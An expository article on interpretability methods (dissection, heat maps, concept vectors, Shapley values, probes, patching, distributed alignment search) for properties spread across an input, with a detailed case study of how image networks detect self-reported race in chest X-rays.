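# Interpreting properties that are spread across a whole input

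## Properties of a whole input and the methods used to study them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections between these units. Interpretability research tries to work out which features of the input a trained network detects, how it encodes them, and which of them its output depends on. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers and features that a person can point to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows one unit that responds to table lamps and another that responds to bicycle wheels.

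A bicycle wheel occupies one part of a photograph, so covering that part hides the wheel, but repainting the sky does not affect it. Evidence of the rider's age is spread across skin, hair, posture and clothing, so a viewer can usually still make a fair guess with any one of these covered.

A property is *localized* when one region of an image, or one span of words in a text, carries it. It is *diffuse* when it belongs to the input as a whole and no single region or span is its sole carrier. The sentiment of a review, the intent behind a request and the honesty of an answer are diffuse. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods that match human concepts to the internals of image networks, similarly separates attributes of a whole sample, such as rainy weather or contrast, from objects, parts of objects, and attributes of an object such as its material or colour. The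 distinction is not always sharp. Gender counts as an attribute of an object in that scheme, but within the outline of a person it is about as diffuse as age.

A network may use localized evidence to identify a diffuse property. For example, a classifier that estimates age might rely on grey hair alone. It might also rely on a style of photograph typical of one decade, which would be a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not the property the classifier is meant to estimate. Researchers have to check how widely the evidence is spread for each network.

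### Spread over the input and spread over the network

For every position in the input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. The positions are patches in an image and *tokens* in a text, which are the words or word fragments that a language model processes one by one. Each number in the list is the output of one unit. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so researchers can test whether a property varies along some *direction* in that space. A direction may match a single unit or combine hundreds of them.

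A property that is spread across the input can be confused with one whose representation is spread across the network's units, but neither implies the other.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained to recognize places. Each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Yet the rotated layer could support exactly the same classifications, because a later layer can undo the rotation. A network can therefore represent a localized thing, such as a lamp, in a way that no single unit reveals.

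Conversely, a property that is spread across the input can be concentrated in a model's activations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how small language models classify film reviews. They found one direction that distinguishes positive from negative text and is active even at punctuation marks and other tokens that have no sentiment of their own. Removing that direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. The sentiment of a clause is spread across its words, but part of what the model had computed about it was represented along one direction at one comma. The results of a search over the input and a search over the activations can therefore differ on how spread out a property is without either being wrong.

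### Where the assumption of a location enters

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, scores a unit by how well the places where it is active match the places where people have marked a concept. The researchers first assembled a set of images with human labels for objects, parts, materials, colours, textures and scenes. For each unit they then found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the data. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and kept the region above that level. The score is the area that this region shares with the marked region, divided by the area that the two cover together:

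$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where unit $k$ is strongly active, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. *IoU* stands for intersection over union. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

Most labels in the data follow outlines down to the pixel, but scenes and textures have no outline, so their labels cover the full image. This puts diffuse properties at a disadvantage. A unit that was active in every picture of a street and no others would identify streets perfectly. But if it was active over only 3% of each picture's area, its IoU would be 0.03, and the unit would not count as a detector.

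*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes two further objections. It finds the threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low, and it points out that overlap does not show whether removing the unit would change what the network does. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable, which partly answers the first objection but does not address the second.

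Heat maps make a related assumption. A *heat map*, also called a saliency or attribution map, colours each part of an input by how much it is said to have mattered to the output. In one widely known method, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer holds a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the image some feature is present. For every feature map $A^k$ they compute how fast the score $y^c$ of the class in question would rise if the map's values rose, and average this over the $Z$ positions:

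$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The second formula multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and sets negative values to zero with the function ReLU. This gives a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used. They then enlarge the map and lay it over the picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues also judged their maps by location. They compared a box around the largest bright area with a box that people had drawn around the object, and checked whether the brightest point fell on the object. They also covered patches of the image one at a time and correlated the changes in the network's score with the map. The rank correlation was a modest 0.254, higher than for the earlier methods they compared. The box and point tests can't be applied to a statement such as "the person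 in this picture is about sixty", because it has no correct box or point.

In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hair, from which the researchers inferred that the network had learned a gender stereotype. A count of the training pictures supported this inference, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the pictures, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps located the face, but the researchers had to infer from the maps and the count that the relevant property was gender rather than age or expression. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, makes the more general point that attribution maps show where a model's evidence lies but not what the model detects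 there. In Fel's tests with users, the maps were enough to expose biases in simple settings but helped little in complex ones.

A *deletion test* removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. People often use it to grade heat maps. In the version from *RISE* (2018), a program blacks out pixels in the order the map ranks them, runs the network again after each step, and plots the output against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that the output should drop quickly if the most important pixels are removed first, so a smaller area indicates a better map. An *insertion test* instead adds pixels to an empty image, and a larger area is better. Both tests depend on the parts having an order of importance.

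### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an early method that doesn't require the user to mark where a concept appears in an input. The user defines the concept by supplying examples of it, such as thirty pictures of striped things, along with a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in some layer. The *concept activation vector* is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points toward the examples.

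The next step asks whether the network's output is sensitive to that direction. Let $f(x)$ be the activation of input $x$, let $h_k$ be the rest of the network up to its score for class $k$, and let $v_C$ be the concept vector with length one. The sensitivity is the rate at which the class score would change if the activation moved slightly along the vector:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

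The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs in the class for which the sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 for "striped" in the class "zebra" means that for nearly every zebra picture, a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. Kim and colleagues stress that the sensitivity is one number for a concept on a whole input, whereas a saliency map has one number for each pixel. The sensitivity can therefore be used for concepts such as gender or race. They report that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a standard image classifier whose labels had never included gender.

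Any set of pictures, even a random one, will yield some vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a stricter check that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another.

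Kim and colleagues also compared TCAV with saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each picture, and varied how often the word was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to find out how much each one relied on the picture and how much on the word. The TCAV scores closely matched this ground truth. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for the same networks and judged whether the picture or the word mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

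Schwalbe notes that TCAV uses a layer's whole activation at once, while Network Dissection uses single positions, and that it is hard to locate a concept in the input when it is defined only for whole images. The TCAV score also depends on the sign of a property's effect on each input and not on its size, so a property with a tiny effect on every input can score as high as one that decides the outcome.

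### Redundant, additive and joint properties

Diffuse properties differ in how their parts combine. For example, an input might have three parts, each with a value of 1 when present and 0 when removed, and a network might output 1 when all three are present and 0 when none is. The parts can combine in at least three ways to produce these outputs.

- The output is the *maximum* of the parts. The property is *redundant*: any one part is enough. A review that calls a film dreadful in three separate sentences is close to this.
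- The output is the *average* of the parts. The property is *additive*, as the overall brightness of a picture is.
- The output is the *product* of the parts. The property is *joint*: it appears only when every part is there. A request might consist of three sentences that are innocent singly and dangerous together.

Many heat maps rest on the *Shapley value*, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine the parts arriving one after another in random order. The Shapley value of a part is the amount by which the output rises when that part arrives, averaged over all possible orders. With $D$ for the set of all $d$ parts and $u(S)$ for the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives it as

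$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

For a redundant property, the first part added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the others don't change it. For a joint property, only the last part added raises the output, again from 0 to 1. For an additive property, each part raises it by 1/3. Each part comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third, so its average contribution is 1/3 in all three cases. The same result follows from two of the axioms behind the Shapley value. *Efficiency* requires the values to add up to the full change in output, here 1, and *symmetry* requires equal values for parts that make equal contributions.

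Two simpler measures do separate the cases. The first is how much the output falls when one part is removed, $u(D) - u(D\setminus\{i\})$. The second is how much the output rises above the baseline when only that part is present, $u(\{i\}) - u(\emptyset)$.

| How the parts combine | Shapley value of each part | Fall when one part goes | Output with only one part left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (maximum) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
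| Additive (average) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Joint (product) | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The correct Shapley heat map is even for all three properties, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. Deletion is also misleading on its own. Removing each part in turn from the redundant input changes nothing, so someone might conclude that the network ignores every part.

The same arithmetic shows a problem with using deletion curves to grade maps, where a smaller area under the curve is supposed to indicate a better map. If we remove the three parts one by one and join the points with straight lines, the area is 5/6 for the redundant property, 1/2 for the additive one and 1/6 for the joint one. These differences come entirely from how the network combines the parts, because the parts are interchangeable and no map could order them better.

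With real inputs, one must also decide what replaces a removed part. *Explaining by Removing* lists the options: zeros, grey pixels, blurring, averages over other data, or content that a generative model produces from the rest of the input. It notes that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. Generated replacements have a more specific weakness with diffuse properties. If one cuts the cheek out of an old man's portrait and lets a model complete the picture, the model will probably generate an old man's cheek. The deletion then changes little, and the information about age looks redundant whether or not the network treats it that way. The amount of computation is another obstacle. Removing parts one at a time takes one run per part, but an exact Shapley value for $d$ parts needs all $2^d$ combinations, so in practice programs sample them.

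### Reading a property from activations

The remaining methods work on activations and leave the input unchanged. They support claims of different strength: that information about a property is present in the network, that changing this information changes the output, or that the network uses the information when it runs normally. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Harding that includes the third claim as a condition. Under this "use criterion", a pattern of activation represents a feature for some task only if the system uses the pattern's information to perform that task.

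A *linear probe* tests for presence. One freezes the network, collects its activations on inputs with and without the property, and trains a linear classifier on them. The probe multiplies each number in the activation $a$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot a + b)}}$$

The weight vector $w$ gives a direction, and the constant $b$ shifts the threshold. A text has one activation per token, so a probe for a whole text also needs a *pooling* rule that combines the activations or scores into one.

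The usual measure of a probe is its *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen input with the property a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC is also used for the deletion test, but there it refers to the area under a different curve, and a low value is good.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between an activation and a property, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the property than the input did. A successful probe shows that the information is still present at the probed layer and that a linear rule can extract it. A probe could recover age from the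 activations of a network trained to recognize hats even if the network makes no use of age.

The *difference-of-means direction* is simpler and needs no training. It is the average activation of the inputs with the property, $P$, minus the average activation of the inputs without it, $N$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} a_x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} a_x$$

The direction captures every average difference between the two groups. If the older people in a set of photographs also wear glasses more often, the direction will partly represent glasses. By itself, it shows only that the property is present, but it can be used in the interventions below.

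### Changing activations

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs:

$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

If adding a sentiment direction to a model's activations turns the continuation of a film review from praise to complaint, then changing the activations along that direction affects the output. This does not establish that the network uses the direction without the intervention, because a large $\lambda$ can push the activations to values that no real input produces. Tigges and colleagues, who steered a model this way, were cautious about their result for that reason, but the smoothness of the change and separate patching tests gave them some confidence in it.

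*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one that the same network produced on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Repeating this over layers and positions locates the components that deal with the landmark. It does not reveal components that would treat both prompts alike, such as any that register that the sentence is in English.

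Patching traces the difference between two inputs, and a suitable pair is hard to find for a diffuse property. Changing one word is enough to replace the Colosseum with the Louvre, but no equally small edit makes a face thirty years older and changes nothing else. Pairs are easier to build for text. Tigges and colleagues built pairs of short reviews with the same length and format, swapping the words that carry the sentiment. Sometimes the data already come in pairs. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a chatbot's answers), uses the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt as its two inputs.

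Patching can also be confined to one direction. *Directional patching* leaves the activation as it is except for its component along the direction, which it sets to the value from the other input. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$a' = a + \big((a_{\text{source}} - a)\cdot \hat v\big)\,\hat v$$

*Ablation* removes a component outright, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over some data. *Directional ablation* removes only the part along one direction:

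$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

If the network then loses an ability, this is evidence that it was using what lay along the direction. Neither a probe nor steering provides this kind of evidence. The quality of the evidence depends on what replaces the removed value. *reward-lens* labels zero ablation as outside the normal range of activations by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they prefer values from a real second input to both.

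Redundant and joint combinations occur among a network's components as well as among the parts of an input. The "clean" run shows the behaviour and the "corrupted" run does not. Patching a component's corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is *necessary*, and patching its clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient*. Suppose two components feed a third that needs both of them, as in a logical AND. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If the third needs only one of them, as in an OR, corrupting only one does nothing, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise concludes that the right direction of patching depends on the kind of circuit.

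Redundancy makes it harder to interpret an ablation that has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components in language models that take over when others fail, and cite one study in which these components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If ablating a sentiment direction at one comma changes little, the model may not use the information at that comma, or it may store the same information at three other commas.

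A positive result can mislead because patched activations are partly artificial. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the natural activations. In real models, they found such departures with patching along mean differences and with other common methods. Some are harmless because later layers do not respond to the change. Others can activate pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs, and the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

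### Searching for the direction that matters

A probe or a difference of means finds a direction that separates two groups of inputs, and the network may depend on a different one. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, looks for the direction by its effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, begin with a hypothesis about the steps by which the network solves its task, written as a simple program. The program predicts what the output should become if one intermediate value came from another input. DAS then adjusts the direction, with the network itself frozen, until patching along it produces the predicted outputs as often as possible:

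$$\hat v^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat v} \sum_{\text{base, source}} \text{Loss}\big(\text{output after patching along } \hat v,\ \text{output the program predicts}\big)$$

The general form of DAS searches for a rotation $R$ of the whole activation space. It rotates the activations of both inputs, exchanges a chosen set of coordinates, and rotates back, so a variable can take up several dimensions. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures success as the share of exchanges after which the network's output matches the program's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS with the methods that first specify *what* a network computes and then search for *where*. A search can therefore fail because the guess about the program is wrong, even if the network solves the task in some other orderly way.

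Geiger and colleagues show why a rotation is needed using a network with two hidden units that computes a logical AND. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1. The hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the hidden values sum to more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true". If the first unit held $x_1$, copying its value from the second case into the first would change $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and switch the output to "true". Instead, the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees before the exchange makes the first coordinate exactly $x_1$, and the exchange then correctly gives "true". The network holds the two inputs separately, but in directions that don't match any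 single unit.

Their main experiment tests a joint property, as in the worked example. The input is four objects, and the network must classify whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal, so A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D both count as "true". No single object determines the answer. DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy in the best setting, while a search over groups of individual units reached 60%. The researchers then searched within the representation of the first equality for a smaller representation of the first object's identity. Accuracy there was at chance, about 50%, so the network had computed whether the objects were equal and represented that separately from their identities.

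A second experiment used BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again found a perfect match, this time for a variable that records whether one word implies the other. But when the researchers searched inside this representation for the identity of a single word, accuracy was as high as 98%. The representation stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers could work out. DAS can also overfit. In a large enough random network, it raised its accuracy above chance even though the network had learned nothing.

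## Self-reported race in chest X-rays

*Reading Race*, a 2021 preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, reported that standard image networks could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although radiologists have generally assumed that these images give almost no indication of it. The final version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* by Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), appeared in The Lancet Digital Health. In both versions, the researchers use patients' self-reported race and treat it as a social, political and legal construct rather than as genetic ancestry. They also looked for a part of the image that held the information about race, but did not find one.

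The main experiment used ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, trained on each of three large collections of chest X-rays in turn. The networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and of 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from a collection they had not been trained on. Networks for other kinds of scan reached 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later compared a *foundation model*, a large network meant for reuse in many tasks, with three radiologists who had more than ten years' experience in chest imaging. The radiologists labelled race, sex and age on 480 X-rays, and a linear probe predicted the same attributes from the model's activations. The study describes the model's encoding of these attributes as beyond human levels.

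### The search for a location

Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM heat maps for randomly chosen patients and found no anatomical structure that stood out consistently. Gichoya and colleagues then covered the highlighted area of each X-ray with the smallest rectangle that contained it, ran the same network on the covered images, and reported AUCs of at least 0.67. The preprint's text gives a figure above 0.86, but its table lists 0.88 for Asian patients and 0.79 for Black and White patients, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for the uncovered images. The size of the drop is therefore unclear, but all the reported AUCs are well above chance.

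In another test, the researchers used a program to separate the lungs from the rest of each X-ray, then ran the network on each part separately. According to the preprint, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.87 without the lungs and 0.68 to 0.74 with only the lungs. The network did better than chance on both parts, but worse than on the whole image.

For most of the remaining tests the researchers altered the images first and then trained new networks on them. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 3 by 3 cells. When they blacked out one cell and trained on the rest, the AUC for telling White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91, whichever cell was missing. A network of the same type had reached 0.94 on whole images. They also trained networks on a single cell, enlarged to the size of a full picture. Banerjee and colleagues give these AUCs:

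| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle row | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom row | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The top row comes close to full redundancy, where any one part would be enough, and the bottom centre cell is the main exception.

The results for blacking out a cell are weaker evidence of redundancy than they look. Suppose that each cell held independent evidence, and that the networks' scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_i)$ for cell $i$, the best combination of all nine cells would have

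$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}\Big)$$

With the values in the table, independent cells would together give above 0.99, and still about 0.99 without the best cell. Removing one of the nine cells therefore lowers performance only slightly, whether or not the cells repeat each other. The result with all nine cells is stronger evidence. The network reached only 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the best single cell and over 0.99 for independent cells, so much of the evidence in one cell must repeat the evidence in others.

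The researchers found a similar redundancy across levels of detail. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns that range from coarse to fine. A *low-pass filter* removes the fine patterns and leaves a blurred image, and a *high-pass filter* removes the coarse ones and leaves edges and grain. Networks trained on high-pass images kept a high AUC even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blurring was severe. The preprint also describes networks trained on just one of six narrow bands of detail. Five of the bands gave AUCs of 0.84 to 0.87, and the finest gave 0.75. Even pictures reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave 0.63 to 0.66.

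### Information in the data and reliance by a model

Retraining on altered images and masking the input of a fixed network measure different things. Let $D$ be the set of all parts of an image, $x_S$ an image in which only the parts in $S$ remain, and $f_S$ a network trained on such images. The two measurements are

$$A_{\text{data}}(S) = \text{AUC of } f_S \text{ on } x_S, \qquad A_{\text{model}}(S) = \text{AUC of } f_D \text{ on } x_S$$

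The first estimates how much information about race the parts in $S$ contain. This estimate can be too low, because better training might extract more. The second depends on which information one particular network learned to use.

Blacking out a cell and retraining without it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the cell matters. Suppose every cell of the grid held an identical copy of the information, and a network used only the copy in the top left. Blacking out that cell would reduce the network's AUC to 0.5, but a new network trained without the cell would perform just as well as the original because it would learn to use another copy.

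The grid experiments all involved retraining, so they show that the data are redundant but not whether a network trained on whole images uses one cell or all nine. The heat-map and lung tests provide evidence on that question. In the lung test, the network did better than chance with only the lungs and with only the rest of the image, so it could use information from both. The size of the drops in accuracy is harder to interpret. An X-ray with a black rectangle in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and some of the drop may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the missing information.

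The results for blurring differ in the same way. Blurring the test images reduced the AUC of a network trained on normal images to between 0.64 and 0.72, whereas networks trained on low-pass images tolerated a good deal of blurring. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different amounts of blur, but it suggests that the original network relied on fine detail that it could have learned to do without.

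Which measurement matters depends on the purpose. A developer who crops images in the hope of preventing a network from detecting race will train a new network on the cropped images, so the retraining results are the relevant ones. Those results led Gichoya and colleagues to doubt that such a fix could work. Someone auditing a network already in use needs to know what that network relies on.

### What the signal might be

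To find out what this spread-out information consists of, Gichoya and colleagues tested how well several candidates predicted race without the image. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patient's disease labels gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for networks given the images. Networks also reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 on patients with no disease finding.

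The researchers also tested whether the networks relied on bone density, because earlier research had found higher average density in Black patients. Dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, so they limited every pixel to 60% of full brightness and trained new networks. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 in one collection and 0.94 in another.

These tests make it unlikely that any single candidate is the whole explanation. They are less conclusive about combinations, as the researchers acknowledge. Recorded labels are also crude summaries of what an image shows. Body mass index, for example, does not distinguish fat from muscle. The researchers also note that some bone may have remained visible after they limited the brightness. A network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. The researchers list this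 figure but do not discuss it.

The main challenge to the study is that the networks may detect race from how hospitals take the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues had already given three arguments against this possibility. Their networks worked on X-rays from other hospitals, networks trained on images from a single type of equipment also worked, and in two of the collections all patients went through the same locations and procedures, presumably regardless of race. However, a network could still work at other hospitals if race were associated with the same imaging practices in all of them. Lotter (2024) reexamined the question and, according to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), found that technical settings such as the view position contribute substantially to the detection of race.

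The view position is the direction of the beam. In an anteroposterior (AP) view it enters through the patient's front, which is common for patients who are too ill to stand. In a posteroanterior (PA) view it enters through the back. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) gives the share of AP views in its data as 75.9% for White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. So the way a patient is imaged is not always independent of race. But a difference of this size is not enough by itself. Using only the view to separate White from Black patients would give

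$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.759 - 0.689) = 0.535$$

which is lower than the figure for body mass index. Other settings, such as exposure and the software that turns detector readings into shades of grey, could matter more because they affect every pixel. They would also explain why every part of the picture contains some of the signal.

Research on brightness is consistent with this idea. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether race can be identified from only the number of pixels at each grey level, without any spatial information. Sutariya and Petersen summarize the result as showing that these counts are enough. Gichoya and colleagues found that average brightness alone did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Grey levels depend on both the patient's tissue and the machine, so the pixel-count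 result does not show whether the information comes from anatomy or acquisition.

The 2023 study with generative AI suggests that anatomy partly explains the classifier's predictions. The researchers generated versions of X-rays in which one visible attribute was stronger or weaker, and a panel described which attributes changed along with a race classifier's output. As the predicted probability of "Black" rose, the bones became more conspicuous and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. As it fell, upper lung volume increased. The panel warned that such differences may be confounded, for instance by unequal screening for lung disease. Collarbone position also depends on the patient's posture and the beam angle. The finding about bones is compatible with the earlier brightness test, because a classifier can respond to bones even if a new one could be trained to do without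 them.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite, that models separate racial groups by confounders related to image acquisition rather than by anatomy. The RadDiff system compares two sets of X-rays and describes their differences in words. A language model proposes differences from small samples, and a second model scores each proposal on the full sets. On a test with known answers, the system's first choice was right only 47% of the time, so its explanation of how models separate racial groups is better treated as a hypothesis than as a measurement.

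Race is easier to detect in some kinds of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the networks had predicted race through known confounders. No study has yet settled how much of the signal in chest X-rays comes from the body and how much from the imaging process. Redundancy makes this harder to determine, because either source alone might be enough to predict race.

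### Whether disease classifiers use the information

Hospitals have little reason to use a network that predicts race, but a network trained to find disease might also detect race and use it as a shortcut. To test for this, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect 14 kinds of finding, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a linear probe for race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. In the preprint, they concluded that such networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. They left the probe out of the main text of the published article, but still wrote there that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes.

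Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why the probe does not support that conclusion. They repeated it on several frozen networks, including some that could not have learned to use race in diagnosis:

| Frozen network | AUC of the race probe |
|---|---|
| Trained to find disease, all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
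| Trained to find disease, White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67–0.75 |

The probe predicted race about as well from a network trained on photographs and no X-rays as it did from the disease classifiers. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to establish that a network uses race.

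For example, suppose a network's last layer adds two units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, to get a disease score, and race corresponds to $a_1 - a_2$. A probe could then recover race perfectly from the same two units. But raising $a_1$ and lowering $a_2$ by the same amount changes the race value without changing the disease score. Whether a classifier uses race depends on how its last layer combines the units, which the probe doesn't test because it replaces that layer.

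Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease classifier used race. They trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together and found that the main directions of variation for disease and race were largely separate. In the ordinary disease classifier, they saw no obvious grouping by race. They also corrected the test data for differences in age, disease rates and group size. Before the correction, the classifier wrongly labelled Black patients as free of findings more often than others in one collection, at a rate of 23% against a target of 20%. After the correction, the rate was 20%. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the classifier detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected White patients. They found no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but cautioned that their methods could miss weak effects.

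Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure use by removing the information. They took the activations $X$ of six frozen networks and subtracted $\hat X(a)$, the part that a linear regression could predict from an attribute $a$. They then trained disease classifiers on the activations before and after the subtraction and compared their accuracy:

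$$\text{dependence} = \text{AUC}(X) - \text{AUC}\big(X - \hat X(a)\big)$$

A probe could distinguish Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race lowered the AUC for disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the AUC for disease by 0.018, twelve times as much. Disease prediction depended more on attributes that were strongly associated with the disease in question, and this dependence had little to do with how easily a probe could detect them.

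Kim and colleagues state that their method removes only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still recover race from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.91. They trained a new disease classifier after removing race, so the small drop in performance shows that the classifier does not need the linear signal, but the original classifier may still have used it. Ablating the race direction while leaving the original classifier unchanged would test this more directly. Overall AUC can also stay the same while errors move from one group to another. The average gap in AUC between racial groups was 0.069, far larger than the effect of removing race, and the researchers link it to differences in how common each finding is in each group.

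Other work supports a closer connection between encoding and unequal performance. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) examined classifiers for several X-ray findings and for eye and skin conditions. It probed them for sensitive attributes, including age, sex and, for X-rays, race, and concluded that encoding these attributes leads to fairness gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes measuring how the strength of encoding correlates with fairness. Such a correlation is more informative than one successful probe because it relates the encoded information to what the classifiers do, but it does not exclude a common cause, such as training data that affect both encoding and fairness.

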